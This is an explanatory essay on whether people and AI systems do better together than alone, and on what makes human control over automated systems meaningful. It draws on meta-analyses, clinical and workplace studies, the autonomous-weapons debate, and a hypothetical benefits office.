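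On average, experiments find that people do better with an AI system than without one (augmentation), but that the pair does not outperform whichever of the two is better alone (no synergy). Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI and found an effect size of 0.53 for augmentation (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). Only 171 of those results came from experiments that also tested the AI system alone. In these, the pair did worse than the better of the two, with an effect size of −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18).

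### Reading the two numbers

The effect size here is Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a small correction because small samples exaggerate the difference. Suppose benefits clerks without AI average 60 out of 100 on a test of difficult claims, with a standard deviation of 10. A g of 0.53 would mean that clerks with AI average 65.3. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average clerk with AI would do better than about 70% of clerks without it. Because g has no units, Vaccaro and colleagues could pool experiments on speed, accuracy and creative quality, though they warn that equal gains on these may not matter equally to an employer.

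AI agents did most of the reviewing, under rules the researchers had registered in advance. A paper qualified if it was in English, had passed peer review, and reported how well people performed a task both alone and with a generative AI system. The researchers began with two databases and twelve earlier reviews, and the agents then looked for papers that cited, or were cited by, each paper that qualified. This produced 15,495 records. The agents kept 2,403 after screening titles and abstracts, and 420 after reading the full papers. They then extracted the scores and recorded features such as the type of task and how people and AI divided it.

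The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they call a sanity check. They also had a model from another developer repeat samples of the work. Its results matched 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-text decisions. It also rechecked the figures for 30 papers and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. The process repeats on a schedule, so the estimates will change as new papers appear. But peer review is slow, and many of the models in these experiments are older than the ones people now use.

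Results varied widely around both averages. The I² statistic, which estimates how much of the variation between results reflects something other than chance in the sampling of participants, was about 93% for augmentation and 94% for synergy, so neither average is a good forecast for a particular office or hospital. Excluding the eight most unusual of the 54 experiments on synergy reduced the shortfall from 0.35 to 0.20. The augmentation figure may be somewhat too high, because smaller experiments tended to report larger gains. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, define complementarity as a yes-or-no property of one way of working together, on one task and one set of cases, so the term does not apply to human-AI collaboration in general.

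### Who was better to begin with

The same three researchers had found the same pattern in earlier experiments, mostly on AI systems that classify or predict. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 but fell short of whichever did better alone, people or the AI system, by 0.23. Every experiment had tested the AI system alone, so the researchers could sort all the results by which of the two did better. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.46 where people were better, but fell short of the AI system alone by 0.54 where the AI system was better.

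Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments, which used the same interface, the same pool of participants and AI systems that were right 73% of the time. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with AI, which was still four points below the AI alone. When the task was to identify birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with AI, higher than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. In more than 95% of the systems they reviewed, a person made the final decision, so the results depended heavily on that judgement.

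The type of task also mattered. In the 2024 review, human-AI pairs fell short by 0.27 when people chose among fixed options, but came out ahead by 0.19 when they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain was based on only 34 results and could have been due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues thought generative AI might do well on open-ended tasks, but they still found an average shortfall in their 2026 review, which covers only generative AI.

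The newer review does give some support to another of their suggestions, dividing the work. Experiments that gave people and AI different parts of a task showed more augmentation and more synergy than the rest. Augmentation was also greater in experiments where the AI system gave explanations, whereas the 2024 review had found no detectable difference from explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory. They tested each feature separately, without correcting for the number of tests, and the effects of features that occur together in the same experiments are hard to separate.

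### The arithmetic of correction

Some simple arithmetic shows why a better AI system is harder to improve on. Suppose the system is right with probability a. A person reviews every answer, wrongly overturns a share o of the correct ones, and fixes a share c of the errors. Their joint accuracy is

a(1 − o) + (1 − a)c

Suppose the benefits system is right 90% of the time, and the clerk overturns 5% of its correct decisions and fixes 30% of its errors. Out of 1,000 claims, the system decides 900 correctly and 100 wrongly. The clerk overturns 45 of the correct decisions and fixes 30 of the errors, which leaves 885 correct decisions (88.5%), 15 fewer than the system would have made alone. To improve on the system, she would have to fix more than 45 of its 100 errors, so c must exceed 0.45.

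In general, the clerk helps only if c is greater than o × a/(1 − a). The term a/(1 − a) is the odds that the system is right, which rise from 9 at 90% accuracy to 99 at 99% accuracy. In the table, the clerk's habits stay the same and only the system changes.

| System alone | Correct decisions spoiled, per 1,000 claims | Errors repaired, per 1,000 claims | Joint accuracy | Share of errors she must repair to help |
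|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 60 | 82% | more than 20% |
| 90% | 45 | 30 | 88.5% | more than 45% |
| 95% | 47.5 | 15 | 91.75% | more than 95% |
| 99% | 49.5 | 3 | 94.35% | more than 495%, which is impossible |

At 99% accuracy, there are only ten errors to find. If she corrected all of them but still overturned 5% of the correct decisions, the office's accuracy would fall to about 95%. She could avoid this loss only by overturning fewer correct decisions. If she corrects 30% of the errors, she can overturn no more than about one in 330 correct decisions without lowering accuracy.

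The formula treats the clerk's habits as fixed, but in practice they will change with the system. A clerk who sees one error in a hundred decisions gets little practice at recognising errors, and automation bias makes her less likely to look for them. It also makes her less likely to overrule a correct decision. The errors that remain in a very good system may be ones that people would make too. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes this point about research, where humans and machines can make the same errors because both draw on the same literature, datasets and conventional assumptions.

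### When disagreement helps

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out the conditions for synergy more generally. For each case they record whether the person's own judgement, the AI system's answer and the final decision were right. They begin with arrangements in which the final decision always follows an answer on which both agree, so only disagreements can make the pair better or worse than either member. Compared with the AI system alone, the pair gains when it rightly sides with the person and loses when it wrongly does so. Synergy therefore requires that when the final decision follows the person over the system, the system is wrong more often than right, which they call human correction. It also requires algorithmic correction, meaning that when the final decision follows the system over the person, the person is wrong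 more often than right.

Together the two conditions are enough for synergy. If the AI system is the more accurate partner, synergy depends only on human correction. As in the clerk example, the person must correct more of the system's answers than they spoil. Campagner and colleagues also prove a version for cases in which the final decision can overrule an answer that the person and the AI system share. The corrections must then outweigh any harm from overruling shared answers that were right.

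They applied this to seven clinical studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI system's answer and then decided. Three studies showed synergy, and in those the clinicians had initially been slightly more accurate than the system. In the other four, the system had been more accurate. The following two studies show how much the result depends on not changing correct answers. The last two rows are calculated from the counts that Campagner and colleagues publish.

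| | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 76% | 77% |
| AI system alone | 80% | 73% |
| Final decision | 77% | 80% |
| AI errors repaired (c) | 66% | 42% |
| Correct AI answers overturned (o) | 20% | 5.5% |

The radiologists reading knee scans corrected two-thirds of the system's errors, a much larger share than the endoscopists did, but they also rejected a fifth of its correct answers.

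Campagner and colleagues call the four failures a "dominance trap" and warn that people who rely too much on a strong system stop correcting it. Their counts suggest the opposite, leaving aside I² and the averages.

In those four studies, when the AI system was right and the clinician's first answer was wrong, the final decision was wrong about two-thirds of the time. When the clinician was right and the system was wrong, the clinician gave up the right answer only about one time in seven. These clinicians lost accuracy mainly by keeping their wrong answers. Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the machine's is a common precaution against automation bias, and it may have made these clinicians reluctant to change their minds. The comparison has no group that saw the AI answer first, so it cannot confirm this.

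### Learning when to intervene

People might become less stubborn, or less trusting, if they found out when they had been wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, object that most experiments never told them. They reviewed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical experiment was one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were correct. Only ten of the 74 papers included that feedback in any condition.

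Berger and colleagues then compared the results with and without feedback. The pair performed worse than the better partner by 0.17 without feedback and better by 0.12 with it, though neither figure differs clearly from zero. The contrast was larger when the AI system explained its answers, which was associated with a shortfall of 0.31 without feedback and a gain of 0.30 with it. Berger and colleagues interpret this to mean that an explanation helps people who can check it against what turned out to be true, and otherwise may only persuade them.

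This is a good reason to distrust a sweeping conclusion from the averages, but it does not show that feedback produces synergy. The gain with explanations and feedback comes from only 24 results, and its margin of error includes zero. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that none of the studies tested feedback by giving it to only some participants. They also examined case-by-case records from three studies and found that participants learned to follow a better-performing AI system when they had useful cues. That would bring a pair closer to the system's accuracy, but to exceed it, people must also learn which of the system's answers to reject.

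Many jobs offer little chance to learn this. The benefits clerk may hear about a wrong refusal only if the claimant appeals, months later, and may never hear about a wrong award. Berger and colleagues note that late or unreliable feedback hinders learning.

### Sending people the right cases

An organisation can also try to improve the combined result by giving people only the cases in which the system is weak. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this approach at Google DeepMind, where the task was to judge whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's AI model, was factually accurate. An AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several human raters.

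The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how often the runs agreed. When no more than 62% of the usable runs agreed, they used the human raters' verdict instead. On these 280 sentences, the fact-checker was right 60.5% of the time and the raters 71.3%, so the switch raised accuracy over the whole set to 89.3%. Jain and colleagues then let the raters see some of the fact-checker's output. The raters relied on it too much when they saw its verdict, reasoning and confidence. Showing them only the search results and quotations it had found raised overall accuracy to 91.3%.

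This is synergy on a realistic task where the AI system was the stronger partner. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off because it performed well on these same sentences, which probably overstates the result a little, although a range of other cut-offs also beat the fact-checker alone. As raters gained practice, the extra evidence stopped helping them, and the more leading kinds of help made them worse. The arrangement left about 85% of the sentences to the AI system with no human verdict, so an organisation that wants a person to confirm every output could not use it.

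### A day's work at Procter & Gamble

Most of these experiments use short, artificial tasks. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) studied professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble as they spent a day developing new product ideas for their own business units. The published version reports on 791 people. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without an AI tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had one commercial specialist and one from research and development. Expert evaluators, who did not know which group had produced a proposal, scored its quality from 1 to 10.

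| Group | Quality compared with one person without AI, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Two people without AI | +0.24 |
| One person with AI | +0.37 |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 |

One person with AI did about as well as two people without it, and adding a second person to work with the AI made almost no difference to the average result. The second person may have mattered more for the best work. About 15% of the proposals from pairs with AI ranked in the top tenth, compared with about 6% of those from people working alone without it. Specialists working alone without AI favoured ideas from their own side of the business, but with AI, specialists from different sides wrote equally technical proposals.

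The AI tool was less helpful for choosing among ideas. Participants came up with five ideas and picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, compared with about 37% for people with AI. The people with AI still wrote better final proposals because they had better ideas to choose from.

The experiment is strong evidence of augmentation in realistic work, although it lasted only a day and most of the partners hardly knew each other. It cannot show synergy because it did not test the AI tool alone. The tool's own score would have been especially interesting because many participants' final proposals took more than three-quarters of their sentences from it.

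### What accuracy leaves out

Average accuracy treats every mistake as equally bad. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) caution that in fields such as radiology and bail decisions, a few rare errors can be extremely harmful, and a person who prevents them may be worth including even if average accuracy falls. The clerk working with the 99% accurate system changes about 50 correct decisions to wrong ones for every three errors she corrects. Her involvement may still be worthwhile if a wrong change means a late payment and a correction saves a family from eviction. It reduces total harm if each correction prevents, on average, more than 16.5 times the harm that a wrong change causes.

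That depends on which errors she corrects, which the overall figure for c does not show. She might catch obvious mistakes in small awards but miss the disastrous refusal. An experiment with 30 cases per person would rarely include an error that occurs once in 10,000 claims, so it could not show whether people catch such errors.

A single test also doesn't measure how working with AI affects people afterwards. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) argues that receiving suggestions and delegating work change what people later know and how they rely on one another. For example, repeated delegation could make team members' expertise more alike, so a team that does well with AI this year might have less to contribute next year.

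Accuracy also doesn't measure who is responsible for a decision. A correct refusal gets the same score whoever made it, but a claimant who wants reasons or a remedy needs somebody who can answer for the decision. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that augmentation is the appropriate test where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026) propose in *Addressing the Synergy Gap* that evaluators also ask whether an organisation can trace who contributed what, and whether people using the system have real choices or merely approve its outputs.

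*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends giving responsibility and authority to whoever has shown competence, while keeping humans appropriately accountable. These aims can conflict when a system is very accurate. The figures may support telling the clerk not to change the system's decisions, but she would then still have to answer for them.

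## What makes human control meaningful?

A clerk has responsibility without control if she must answer for decisions that her office has told her not to change. Her situation fails the standard usually called "meaningful human control." The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Philosophers have since defined it in a way that also applies to cars, hospitals and benefits offices, and that does not require a person to approve every decision.

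### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" dates from *Killer Robots* (2013), a critique of British policy by Article 36, a group that campaigns to prevent harm from weapons. A minister had promised Parliament that the operation of weapons would always be under human control. But in a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence had called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on data from its own sensors. The ministry thought this would be legal if the controlling system properly assessed the principles of the law of war.

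Article 36 replied that somebody always sets some parameters for a weapon's mission, so a promise of "human control" alone rules out almost nothing. It asked the government to commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks. The people planning an attack would need adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's effects. An operator would have to start the attack by a positive action, and those responsible would have to be accountable for the outcome.

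Article 36 (2016) later reduced the idea to two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not control the machine in any substantial sense. The group used "meaningful" to mark the threshold for sufficient control, and left states to negotiate where it lies.

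The words "individual attacks" also matter. The law of war requires the people who plan or decide upon an attack to verify the target, weigh the expected harm to civilians and call the attack off if circumstances change. Article 36 feared that autonomous weapons would stretch the meaning of "an attack". If a week-long search across a province counted as a single attack, one judgement at the start would cover many strikes that nobody had assessed. The group therefore argued that a weapon that operates over a larger area or for a longer time is under less human control, provided the surroundings are equally complex.

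In November 2013, Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* raised the question of what counts as meaningful control with diplomats at the United Nations. Many states welcomed the concept at a meeting in May 2014. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, explains part of the appeal. Diplomats could discuss human control without technical expertise or predictions about how the technology would develop. The idea also fitted existing law, which assigns responsibility for attacks to people.

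The phrase "meaningful human control" also gained support because it was open to interpretation. CNAS (2015), a Washington think tank, attributes it to supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons, but opponents of a ban could accept it too. A campaigner could take it to mean that a person must make every decision to attack. A government developing such weapons could reply that its engineers exercise control by designing a reliable and predictable system. Crootof (2016) observed in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* that states, advocates of a ban and sceptics all supported the principle without agreeing on what it required. Many speakers also dropped "over individual attacks", which left it unclear whether they meant control over an attack, a weapon or certain of its functions.

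### Tracking: does the system respond to the right reasons?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, tried to supply the missing definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They started from an older question about free will, which asks when a person is in control of their own actions. Some writers also credit them with the phrase itself. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, do so in their introduction but later credit Article 36.

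Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted an account of responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that a responsible person has "guidance control". The process that leads to the action must respond to reasons, and it must be the person's own. A man with agoraphobia may see that he ought to go outside and help somebody in the street, yet be unable to do it because his decision process does not respond well enough to a reason he accepts. A brainwashed person's process may respond to reasons, but they are somebody else's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the process through which people act, and turn each requirement into a condition on the system and the people around it.

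They call the first condition tracking. A system must be demonstrably "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many layers of software separate a person from the result. The term comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have changed had the facts been different. Suppose P is the fact that children are present at a target. A system tracks P if two things hold:

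- if children were present, the system would register them;
- if no children were present, it would not register any.

Both statements concern what would happen, so a good record is not enough to establish them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It performed very well on its photographs, but only because it was tracking the background, and most of the wolves stood in snow. It would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf.

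A system under meaningful human control has to track people's reasons as well as the facts. For example, if its commander no longer had reasons to attack, its behaviour would have to change accordingly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that this tracking need not be perfect and that somebody must set a reasonable threshold for each use. A care robot, they argue, should respond more readily to signs of distress than a robot in a shop.

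The reasons a system tracks need not be its operator's. A self-driving car should follow a public authority's traffic rules, even if its passenger has an eccentric view of them. Designers can also improve tracking without changing the software. For example, a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful control on a road with no cyclists.

### Tracing: does anyone understand the system and own the result?

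Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's second condition for human control is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what the system can do and how it may affect the world, and to understand that other people may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. They add this condition because a machine could respond well to moral reasons even if no one involved had that understanding, and they would not call that human control.

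The idea comes from cases such as drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to control the car when she crashes, but her responsibility traces back to her decision to drink when she knew she would drive. Similarly, responsibility for a machine's action may trace back to somebody who was nowhere near the machine at the time.

The tracing condition requires one person to understand both the system's limits and their own responsibility for its use. Suppose that programmers know a weapon's limits well but assume the commander is responsible. The commander accepts that responsibility but, for lack of training, overestimates the weapon. Everybody has acted in good faith, and together they have the necessary knowledge, but nobody both understands the weapon and feels responsible for it. The system therefore fails the condition, leaving a responsibility gap.

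This condition imposes duties before anything goes wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot whose aircraft has a collision avoidance system. The pilot should check beforehand, or have somebody else check, that the cockpit will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. The aircraft's designers have a duty to make this check feasible. If they don't, responsibility may trace back to them.

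Their account takes a middle position in a debate about weapons. Peter Asaro and others had argued that a person must decide to start each attack close to the time it happens. Roorda had replied that commanders keep sufficient control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures before they launch the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control does not require closeness in time or space, but they doubt that a procedure guarantees understanding. A general might complete every form and still not know the things that Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor whom they cite, says a general would have to assess before using an autonomous weapon. These include whether the weapon can comply with the law on that particular battlefield, whether staff could deactivate it immediately and whether the enemy could tamper with its software.

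### The clerk's button and the overnight run

The benefits office could be arranged in two ways. In the first, the clerk confirms 400 letters a day on a screen that shows a name, an outcome and a button. The system learned from old files, in which claims from people living in hostels often failed because documents were missing. It now refuses most claims from hostel addresses, even when the documents are complete.

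Although a clerk handles every decision, this arrangement lacks meaningful human control because it fails both the tracking and tracing conditions. It fails the tracking condition because the office's reason for refusing a claim is that the claimant doesn't qualify, but the system responds to the address. If a claimant in a hostel supplied every document, the outcome would be the same. The clerk does not correct this, because her screen gives her no information to act on. The arrangement fails the tracing condition because nobody involved both understands the system and accepts responsibility for its results. The clerk knows that claimants will blame her but does not know how the system reaches its results. The supplier's engineers know about the weakness but believe that the clerk reads the files.

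In the second arrangement, the system runs at night, when no staff are present. It may grant a claim only if official income records and the published rules clearly support it. It never refuses a claim, and leaves any it does not grant to the staff. A named official set these limits after testing the system on old and deliberately altered claims. She knows which records tend to be out of date, reads a sample of the awards each week and accepts responsibility for any bad ones.

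The outcome here depends on the facts that should decide it. If a claimant's recorded income were too high, the system would not make the award. If the law changed, the official would change the limits, and the awards would change accordingly. The outcome can also be traced to her, although she is asleep while the system runs. This arrangement can therefore meet both conditions even though nobody approves individual awards.

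In Baum and Laux's terms, the clerk is a gate and the official has set a switch in advance. These positions alone don't determine whether the control is meaningful. The clerk could meet both conditions if they had the full file and enough time, and understood the system's weaknesses well. An official who approved the limits without testing them could fail both.

The overnight system could still treat people badly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present their conditions as necessary for meaningful control, and they say that meaningful control doesn't make a system good. They imagine a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law of war but uses it anyway and gains the military advantage she wanted. They count both conditions as met, because the weapon's behavior reflected her aims and reasons, and she is clearly guilty. Meaningful control makes it possible to hold the right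 person responsible, but other rules have to determine what that person may do.

### Conditions for people and properties for systems

"Responsive to moral reasons" is hard for an engineer to test, so others have looked for more practical requirements. In work for NATO in 2019, Boardman and Butcher set out five conditions describing what the person in control needs. These are easiest to understand when applied to the two people in the benefits office.

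| The person must | Clerk confirming 400 letters a day | Official who sets the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Be free to choose | Only in form, if her manager expects her to confirm | Yes |
| Be able to affect what the system does | One letter at a time | Yes, by changing the limits |
| Have time to decide and to act | About 70 seconds a letter in an eight-hour day | Before the run and afterwards, but not during it |
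| Understand the situation well enough | No, since she sees only a name and an outcome | Understands the kinds of claim, but not each claimant |
| Be able to predict the system's behaviour in its surroundings | No | Yes, for the kinds of claim she has tested |

The third row shows a difference from the Delft account. The overnight arrangement fails if the person must have time to intervene while the system is running, but passes if time to set and revise the limits is enough. The definition that Liu and Xu attribute to Boardman and Butcher allows the second reading, because it requires informed choices in time to bring about a desired effect or to prevent harm "now or in the future". That reading seems reasonable for housing benefit, where staff can recover a wrong award, but less so for a missile.

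A group of engineers, designers and philosophers took the opposite approach. They asked what tracking and tracing would require of the system and the organisation around it, and identified four properties.

The first is an explicit "moral operational design domain". Car makers already specify the roads and weather in which an automated vehicle can drive. The moral version also specifies where a system ought to operate. For example, the benefits office might decide that its system should not judge whether a couple has really separated, even if it is technically able to.

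The second property is that people and the AI system have compatible representations of the task, of each other's abilities and of who is in charge. A car is dangerous if the driver believes the car is steering while the car's software treats the driver as in control. Tsamados and colleagues set a similar requirement for human-AI teams.

The third concerns the balance between ability, authority and responsibility. Nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. A hiring manager may have the final say over an AI system's recommendations, but if he approves them without assessing the candidates, his authority exceeds his ability to use it. The clerk is worse off, because she is responsible for refusals that she has little real authority to change and no means of judging.

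The fourth property is an explicit link between what the system does and the decisions of people who know they are responsible. When the official sets a limit, she should know what she is taking responsibility for. If someone later finds a bad award, they should be able to trace it to her decision through the records.

The two lists work best together. Boardman and Butcher's five conditions are for checking whether a particular person could control the system at a particular time. They don't require that person to accept responsibility for the result, which the four design properties cover along with the surrounding organisation. But an organisation could document all four properties without checking whether its staff have time to read. The team that proposed the properties considers them necessary but not sufficient, and treats them as matters of degree. Neither list sets a numerical threshold,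 so someone still has to decide how much time or understanding is enough.

### Is the phrase too vague?

This lack of thresholds is the oldest complaint about meaningful human control. Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, blames the word "meaningful" for much of the failure to agree on international rules after more than twelve years of talks. He says some people take it to require a hand on the trigger, while others are satisfied if an engineer wrote the targeting code years earlier. He thinks the word has lost meaning as states have argued about it.

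Article 36 had answered an early version of this complaint by arguing that changing the adjective achieves little, because "appropriate", "effective" and "sufficient" are just as vague until somebody specifies the elements of control. The elements it proposed were predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user; timely human judgement with a chance to intervene; and accountability. UNIDIR added that the law of war already relies on terms that its treaties do not define, such as "unnecessary suffering".

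Crootof also saw benefits in an imprecise standard for a new technology, but she argued that meaningful human control should be interpreted as adding to the existing rules on distinguishing civilians, avoiding disproportionate harm and taking precautions, never as weakening them. Otherwise, a state might defend a less accurate weapon on the ground that a person had fired it.

These replies were persuasive while the phrase was still a way to start a negotiation. They have weakened with time, because an open term is useful mainly if the parties go on to define it. But the vagueness may be a result of dysfunctional diplomacy as much as a cause of it. Governments that want different weapons have good reason to keep a term undefined, and Holland Michel himself accepts that the dysfunction of international diplomacy is partly to blame.

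He proposes "mindful" control instead, in which the user is present, conscious, undistracted and aware of the limits of their own judgement. An interface could encourage this by making the user check other sources for signs of civilians before approving an attack. His sharper criticism is that the usual understanding of meaningful control is too passive, because a user can have a kill switch, a chain of command and a checklist without having to think.

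That criticism fully applies to the clerk. But "mindful" has its own problems as a general replacement. It leaves just as much room to dispute how much attention is enough. A perfectly mindful clerk would still see only a name and an outcome. The term also fits badly with systems that run unattended, where people have to do the careful thinking beforehand. Holland Michel makes a more modest suggestion that avoids most of these problems, which is that investigators use mindfulness as one criterion after an incident.

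### What if human reasons conflict?

The relevant reasons often don't favour a single decision, although tracking seems to assume that they do. Guidelines for allocating hospital beds might favour younger patients over older ones and fitter patients over less fit ones, but give no way to choose between a fit older patient and an unfit younger one. People also disagree about whose reasons count. A claimant, a caseworker and a finance minister may each want the benefits system to respond to different reasons.

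Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concede that saying which reasons are relevant means taking a moral position, so two people can accept the tracking condition and still disagree about whether a given system meets it. They regard this as a feature of the concept, which requires designers to identify the relevant people and reasons for each setting before they build anything.

For cars, the reply works fairly well because a legislature has already settled most of the conflicts in its traffic rules. It is less helpful where the rules give no answer. If the reasons favour neither patient, a system that chooses the younger and one that chooses the older both seem to track the reasons equally well, so the condition gives no basis for choosing between the two systems. But a system could respond to the conflict by recognising that the rules don't settle it and passing the case to a person, as the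 overnight benefits system does with every doubtful claim. This works only if people are available and there is time to wait for them.

### Can responsibility fall on someone without power?

Read literally, the tracing condition requires somebody who understands the system and knows that others may hold them responsible, but it does not explicitly require that this person be able to change anything. Suppose the official discovers that the income records are badly out of date and asks to suspend the overnight run, but her director refuses. She still meets the condition as written, because she understands the system and expects to take the blame.

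Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would reject this reading. They insist that tracing is more than a way to find somebody to blame, because it requires people who are "capable and motivated" to prevent bad outcomes. They also warn that holding people legally responsible without real control is unfair and hard to enforce in court. The point is clearer in the rule that responsibility must not exceed authority, which here moves responsibility from the official to the director who refused her request. An organisation can still ignore the rule and blame the official. The concept can show that this blame is misplaced but can't prevent it.

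### An attempt to measure it

Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025), at the Dutch research organisation TNO, tried to measure how meaningful human control was in an experiment they ran in February 2021, when Dutch hospitals feared running out of beds for COVID-19 patients. Twenty-one people with no medical training played a doctor who had to send each patient to intensive care, to an ordinary ward or home. Each round had sixteen patients, three intensive care beds and six ward beds, and too many of the patients were severely ill for the beds available.

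Participants first did the task alone. They then answered questions about whether a patient's age, gender, marital status and profession should affect who gets a scarce bed, and the software used their answers to build a personal agent for each of them. After that, they worked with an AI agent in three team designs, in random order. In one design, the agent gave information and advice. In another, it handled the patients the participant assigned to it. In the third, it decided about every patient based on the guidelines and the participant's stated values.

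Van den Bosch and colleagues divided meaningful control into three parts and measured each. For subjective control, participants rated how much control they had and how content they were with a sample of the decisions. For normative control, the researchers counted the decisions that a medical expert had judged compatible with the ethical guidelines. For moral control, they scored each decision +1 if it fitted the participant's stated values, −1 if it went against them and 0 if it was unrelated.

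| Team design | Compliance with guidelines | Average moral control score |
|---|---|---|
| Participant alone | Lowest | −0.02 |
| Agent advises, participant decides | Second highest | 0.12 |
| Participant and agent divide the patients | Highest | −0.22 |
| Agent decides from prior instructions | No significant difference from working alone | −0.14 |

Overall, 54% of decisions complied with the guidelines, partly because there were too few beds to comply every time. Neither self-rated control nor contentment with the decisions differed significantly between the designs. The moral control scores were indistinguishable from zero throughout. But participants reported a lighter moral burden when the agent decided everything, and several told the experimenter that they felt less involved.

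Van den Bosch and colleagues state in their abstract that the measures were sensitive enough to detect the effects of team design, and that participants could exercise more control when the agent advised them or shared the patients with them. Of the three measures, only compliance with the guidelines supports this. With 21 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference in the other two measures, so the results do not show that the designs gave people equal control.

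Even the compliance result is hard to interpret. Everyone worked alone first, so some of the later improvement may have come from practice. The agents also had the guidelines built in, so a team could comply because its software did, regardless of what the human contributed. Van den Bosch and colleagues call compliance a weak measure because a team can follow the rules without anyone controlling it.

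The score can also penalize people who are in control. Some participants noticed that following the guidelines for each patient would soon fill the intensive care beds, so they sent a severely ill but fit patient to the ward to keep a bed free for someone in worse condition. They were responding to a good reason and accepting a trade-off, which is close to what tracking requires. Yet the score for that patient could record a violation, even if the choice improved compliance later in the round.

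The moral control measure has a different weakness. When the agent made every decision, it had a model of the participant's own values, so if those values had determined many decisions, the score should have been clearly positive at least in that condition. It was slightly negative. The illness and the shortage of beds may have left little room for the stated values to affect decisions. Van den Bosch and colleagues mainly suspect their method of eliciting values, which asked people to judge general statements about age or marriage and did little to evoke the emotions of a real decision.

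The experiment is also a poor test of whether people can control a system by setting its limits in advance. The participants answered a short questionnaire and could not try out the resulting agent or revise its instructions. The official in the benefits office, by contrast, had tested her system and knew where it failed. When people give instructions without learning how the system will apply them, the arrangement has trouble with tracing from the start.

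Control could be measured more directly by testing whether a system meets the definitions of tracking and tracing. Tracking concerns how the system would behave under different circumstances, so a tester could change one relevant fact about a patient and see whether the decision changes, then change an irrelevant one and see whether it stays the same. The tester could also alter the human's instructions and check that the system's behaviour changes to match. For tracing, the tester could ask the responsible person to predict the system's decisions on new cases, including some it gets wrong, and to say which of those decisions they would answer for. The results could then be compared with how much control people feel they have. In the TNO experiment, people reported feeling about as much control when the agent made every decision as when they made every decision themselves.

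## Where does human judgement enter at each stage of operation?

The official who set limits for the overnight benefits run did most of her work before the system started. People make many other decisions about an AI system before or after it produces an output, and a pilot in Utah shows nearly all of them. Since 5 October 2026, adults there have been able to get a first prescription for acne without seeing a doctor, from an AI system run by the company Nolla Health. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, patients pay a $4.99 subscription, answer questions about their health and family history, and upload photographs of their faces in different lighting. The system analyses the images and recommends a treatment, and patients then check in every week. At first, physicians approve every prescription. Later they review prescriptions the system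 has already issued, and eventually only a sample of them.

In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish describe a life cycle for military AI that a NATO research group adopted. It begins with law, policy and organisational culture, and continues through design, testing, training and mission planning, the mission itself and a debrief. A system already in service may return to testing because of a new policy or new surroundings. The NATO scheme treats the mission as one stage, but a clinic has to divide the equivalent stage further, because approving a plan, confirming one prescription and taking over a patient's care require different information.

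### Choosing the task

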